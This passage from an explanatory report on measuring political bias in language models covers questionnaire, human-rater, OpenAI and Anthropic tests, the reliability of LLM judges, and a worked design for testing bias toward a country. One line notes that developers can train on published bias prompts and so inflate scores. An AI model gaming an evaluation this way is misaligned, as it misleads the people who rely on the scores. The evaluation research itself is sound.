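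Letting a model reason before it answers can also change the result. With reasoning on, Qwen models scored 0.33 points further left on the economic scale, and their scores varied less across configurations. The two modes also used different settings, such as temperature, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

At least one study has found that wording matters little. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three political questionnaires to seven models with ten different opening phrases. Differences between models accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance in the scores, and differences in wording for less than 2%.

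This result conflicts less with the others than it seems to. Suppose several models' average scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each model's score varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Wording then accounts for 0.4² / (3² + 0.4²), or 1.7% of the variance. Yet the same model's highest and lowest scores across ten wordings would typically differ by about 1.2 points. Wording hardly affects which of two very different models is further left, but it can determine whether a model near the centre appears to lean either way. Sakhawat and colleagues also varied only the phrase before each question, not the order of the answers or the language.

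The Political Compass Test's social scale is supposed to measure attitudes to authority, but models' scores on it had almost no correlation (0.03) with their scores on another questionnaire's authority scale. Their correlation with that questionnaire's scale for cultural progressivism was 0.72. A model that researchers describe as "libertarian" may simply be progressive on cultural questions.

### Asking readers

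Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had readers judge models' answers instead of using questionnaires. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. They showed people the answers in pairs, without naming the models, and asked about the answers' partisan slant. They also asked participants what else they would want to ask a chatbot, and added some of those questions to the study.

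The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments, about 18 each. People, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), participants rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

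The study's main strength is that people in both parties saw a left-wing slant. If only Republicans had seen one, their suspicion of technology companies could have explained it.

However, readers see only the answer itself, so they may not notice that it leaves out an important fact or gets one wrong, and they can't tell how the model would have treated the opposite request. The researchers acknowledge that readers may also see an accurate statement as slanted. They partly avoided this problem by choosing topics that mostly involve trade-offs between values. The same method would be riskier for Country X's law, because part of that dispute is about facts.

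Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the slant that people perceived, apparently because the answers contained more ambivalent wording. This is an improvement for users who dislike one-sided answers, but the Gemma results show that an answer can sound milder and still have the same slant.

The method is also slow and expensive to repeat. The ratings date from the first half of 2025, and the companies have since replaced most of their leading models.

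### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's test, the one with about 500 liberal, neutral and conservative questions on 100 topics, is automatic, so the company can run it on every new model. The model answers freely, and an LLM judge looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the political emotion in the user's question
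- stating a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The judge lists the problems of each kind, then scores the answer's overall bias from 0 to 1. In results OpenAI published in October 2025, the worst scores among its older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These are the latest published scores for this test, but OpenAI has since released several newer models.

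The five categories make the test more useful than a single position on a left-right scale, because a developer can see what to fix.

The overall score is harder to interpret. An average of 0.1 could mean that every answer is slightly biased, or that one in ten is as biased as possible. The score also measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so a model that is equally unfair to both parties would get a bad score even though its average slant is zero.

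OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. For example, if 1% of answers were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

The questions are in English and mostly concern American politics. OpenAI reports that early results from other regions show the same kinds of bias, but it gives no scores for them. The test also leaves out web search, although many users' answers depend on it. A model could therefore do well on the test and still repeat a government's claims about its own courts after finding them online.

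### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tests for political slant by comparing how a model responds to requests from opposite sides. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. One prompt in a pair might ask for an argument in favour of the Democrats' approach to health care, and the other for an argument in favour of the Republicans' approach.

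An LLM judge, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates each pair of answers on three measures. The main one is even-handedness, which requires the two answers to be similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would fail if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The judge also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

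| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

These scores are from November 2025. The Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, so the comparison was not entirely equal. Anthropic notes that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

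More recent scores are higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. On 1,350 pairs, that is about 23 failures instead of 69. The gain came mainly from funny stories with a political point and from requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

Scores this close to 100% no longer distinguish between the best models, and they don't rule out subtler bias. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, did well on Anthropic's prompts but much worse on Phan and colleagues' measure of rhetorical treatment. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so other researchers can check the results, but developers can also train on the prompts, deliberately or by accident.

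The test is also limited because it concentrates on American politics, examines only one answer at a time, and gives every topic equal weight whether or not voters care about it. A model could also be even-handed but inaccurate, for example by supporting both sides with equally detailed but false statistics.

### Judges with slants of their own

Rating tens of thousands of answers would be too expensive without LLM judges. But the judges learn from much the same text as the models they rate, so they may have the same slant.

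The developers' own tests carry an additional risk, which is that a model used as a judge may favour itself or related models. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking as the judge, and that model was also among the best scorers. Anthropic used a Claude model to grade Claude. This does not prove favouritism, but an outside judge would make the results more convincing.

Anthropic did check its judge against others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the individual even-handedness ratings, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The agreement is partly a result of how few pairs fail. Two judges that each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time by luck alone (0.9² + 0.1²). One common correction, called Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges cover:

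kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, so on these assumptions the judges agree moderately well.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts in which the scores from the two judges, Claude and GPT-5, differed most for Llama 4. Where they disagreed, the judges seemed to apply different standards of fairness. Claude failed pairs in which one answer only remarked that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a clearly better argument, but GPT-5 sometimes passed them. A developer can therefore raise or lower a model's score by changing the judge.

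Agreement between judges also doesn't show that people would agree with them. Westwood and colleagues found that language models are poor at predicting whether a person will see another model's answer as biased. Judges are more dependable on simple questions. When Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether a text agreed with a statement, it matched human labels in 99% to 100% of cases. Debevc and colleagues found that automated judges agree on a text's broad stance but not on subjective qualities such as directness. A tester should therefore ask a judge whether an answer calls the law weak and whether it names a source, rather than whether it is fair.

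### Building a test for "Country X's law is weak"

The three tests mostly cover American party politics, so anyone who wants to know whether a model is biased against Country X needs a different one. It can borrow the free-text answers, paired prompts and human raters. Suppose that a tester uses:

- 20 countries, including Country X, its rival, and Country Y, which has a similar statute and enforcement record
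- 5 institutions in each country: the anti-corruption law, the courts, the election commission, the broadcasting regulator and the police
- 4 wordings: a neutral question, a question that assumes the institution is weak, a question that assumes it is strong, and a request for a short briefing
- 3 languages: English, the main language of Country X, and a language that neither X nor its rival uses
- 10 answers to every prompt, each from a new conversation

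That makes 20 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 12,000 answers, or 600 per country and 120 for each institution in each country. The tester asks about every country in all three languages, because using the local language only for Country X could make a difference between languages look like a difference between countries. Native speakers should also check that the translation of "weak" is no harsher than the English word.

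Memory and web search should be off, so that earlier conversations and the day's news don't affect the answers. A separate run with search on would show the answers many users get.

A judge then labels every answer as asserted, attributed, balanced or refused. An answer that attributes an opinion but also endorses it, such as "Critics call the law weak, and they are right", should count as asserted. The judge must also record the direction of each assertion, because "the law is excellent" is as much an unsourced opinion as "the law is weak".

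The results for the anti-corruption laws of Countries X and Y might look like this:

| Label | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted: the law is weak | 30 | 12 |
| Asserted: the law is strong | 5 | 9 |
| Attributed | 35 | 40 |
| Balanced | 30 | 39 |
| Refused | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

Excluding refusals, 30 of the model's 100 answers about X called its law weak without citing a source, compared with 12 of 100 for Y, a difference of 18 percentage points. Excluding refusals doesn't distort this comparison because the model refused equally often for both. If it had refused 60 of 120 requests about X and still called the law weak 30 times, the rate would be 50% of answers but only 25% of requests, and the tester should report both figures.

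### How certain is the difference?

If the test were repeated, chance alone would change the numbers. When all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 11, so the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 29 points. The model probably does call X's law weak more often, but the true difference could be small or very large.

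The answers are not fully independent, though, because the 100 answers about each country come from only 12 prompts (four wordings in three languages), and answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the margin grows to about 20 points and the interval includes zero. Adding wordings would help more than drawing 50 answers from each prompt instead of ten, which would barely narrow the margin because the answers would still come from the same 12 prompts.

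A better calculation uses the pairing. The tester finds the difference between X and Y for each of the 12 prompts, then measures how much those differences vary. Suppose they average 18 points with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is 20 / √12, or 5.8 points, and with only 12 values the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.2. The interval is then about 5 to 31 points.

Another risk is that the tester searches all the results for something interesting. With 20 countries and five institutions, there are 100 possible comparisons with a matched country, and about five would pass the usual 95% threshold even if the model had no bias. A strict correction for 100 comparisons requires a difference of about 3.5 standard errors, or nearly 20 points with the simple formula, so the 18-point difference would not pass. It is good evidence only if the tester chose to compare X and Y's anti-corruption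 laws before seeing the answers.

### Comparing the model with experts

Labels show how a model expresses its opinions, but not whether its view of a particular country is unusually harsh. To test that, the tester can separately ask the model to rate each country from 0 to 100 and compare the ratings with an expert index on the same scale.

Suppose that the model rates Country X at 35 and the index gives it 50, a gap of −15. The tester then subtracts the model's average gap, which reflects its general harshness. If that is −8 over all 20 countries, the result is

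gap specific to X = (35 − 50) − (−8) = −7

X's specific gap of −7 stands out if the other countries' gaps are mostly within 2 points of zero, but not if they commonly reach 10 points in either direction. The tester should also check whether a second index gives the same result.

Rating questions are a form of forced choice and have the same weaknesses. The tester should reverse the scale in half the prompts, so that 0 is sometimes the best score, to check that the model isn't just favouring low numbers.

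### Ruling out other explanations

An 18-point difference could arise because Country X's law is worse than Country Y's. To check, the tester can use the same description of a statute and its enforcement record for both countries, changing only the name, as in the dismissal example. If this cuts the difference from 18 points to 4, only those 4 points could come from the name itself.

Fictional countries can show how much a model's answers differ between countries when none of them is real. The tester describes several invented countries identically and counts how often the model calls each one's law weak. If the rates range from 10% to 20%, a 4-point difference between two real countries is little evidence of bias. The choice of names matters because Bladon and Bent found that a model can favour even an invented country if its name sounds Chinese or English.

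The judge also needs checking, because its errors can make a real bias look smaller. Suppose it catches 90% of the unsourced assertions that a law is weak and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers. The measured rates would then be 30.5% for X and 15.2% for Y instead of 30% and 12%, which shrinks the difference from 18 points to about 15.

Uneven errors are worse, because they can make a model look biased when it isn't. Suppose the true rate is 12% for both countries, but the judge wrongly flags 15% of the other answers about X, perhaps because it associates X with corruption. The measured rates would be 24% for X and 15.2% for Y, a difference of almost 9 points. The tester can reduce this risk by replacing the countries' names before the judge sees the answers. When Abboud and colleagues hid the names from their judge, much of the apparent preference for the United States over China disappeared.

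A second judge, from a different developer and preferably a different country, can label the same answers. People should also label a few hundred of them, half for X and half for Y, so that the tester can estimate each judge's errors for each country. If the 18-point difference appears with only one judge, the human labels can help the tester decide which judge's labels to rely on.

Local experts can find problems that no label captures. A lawyer from Country X might notice that an answer cites a repealed section or leaves out a scandal everyone there knows about. Dragomir and colleagues' experts found many such omissions in answers that sounded balanced. A lawyer who works for the justice ministry may find every criticism unfair, so the tester should recruit experts who disagree about the government, and some from outside the country. Where the government prosecutes critics, the experts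 must be able to stay anonymous.

Finally, the tester should score accuracy separately from opinion, by checking each factual claim in a sample of answers against the act and the court records and reporting the share that is correct. If accuracy and opinion were combined in one score, a model that never calls X's law weak but gets a third of its facts wrong could score the same as one that is always accurate but often opinionated.
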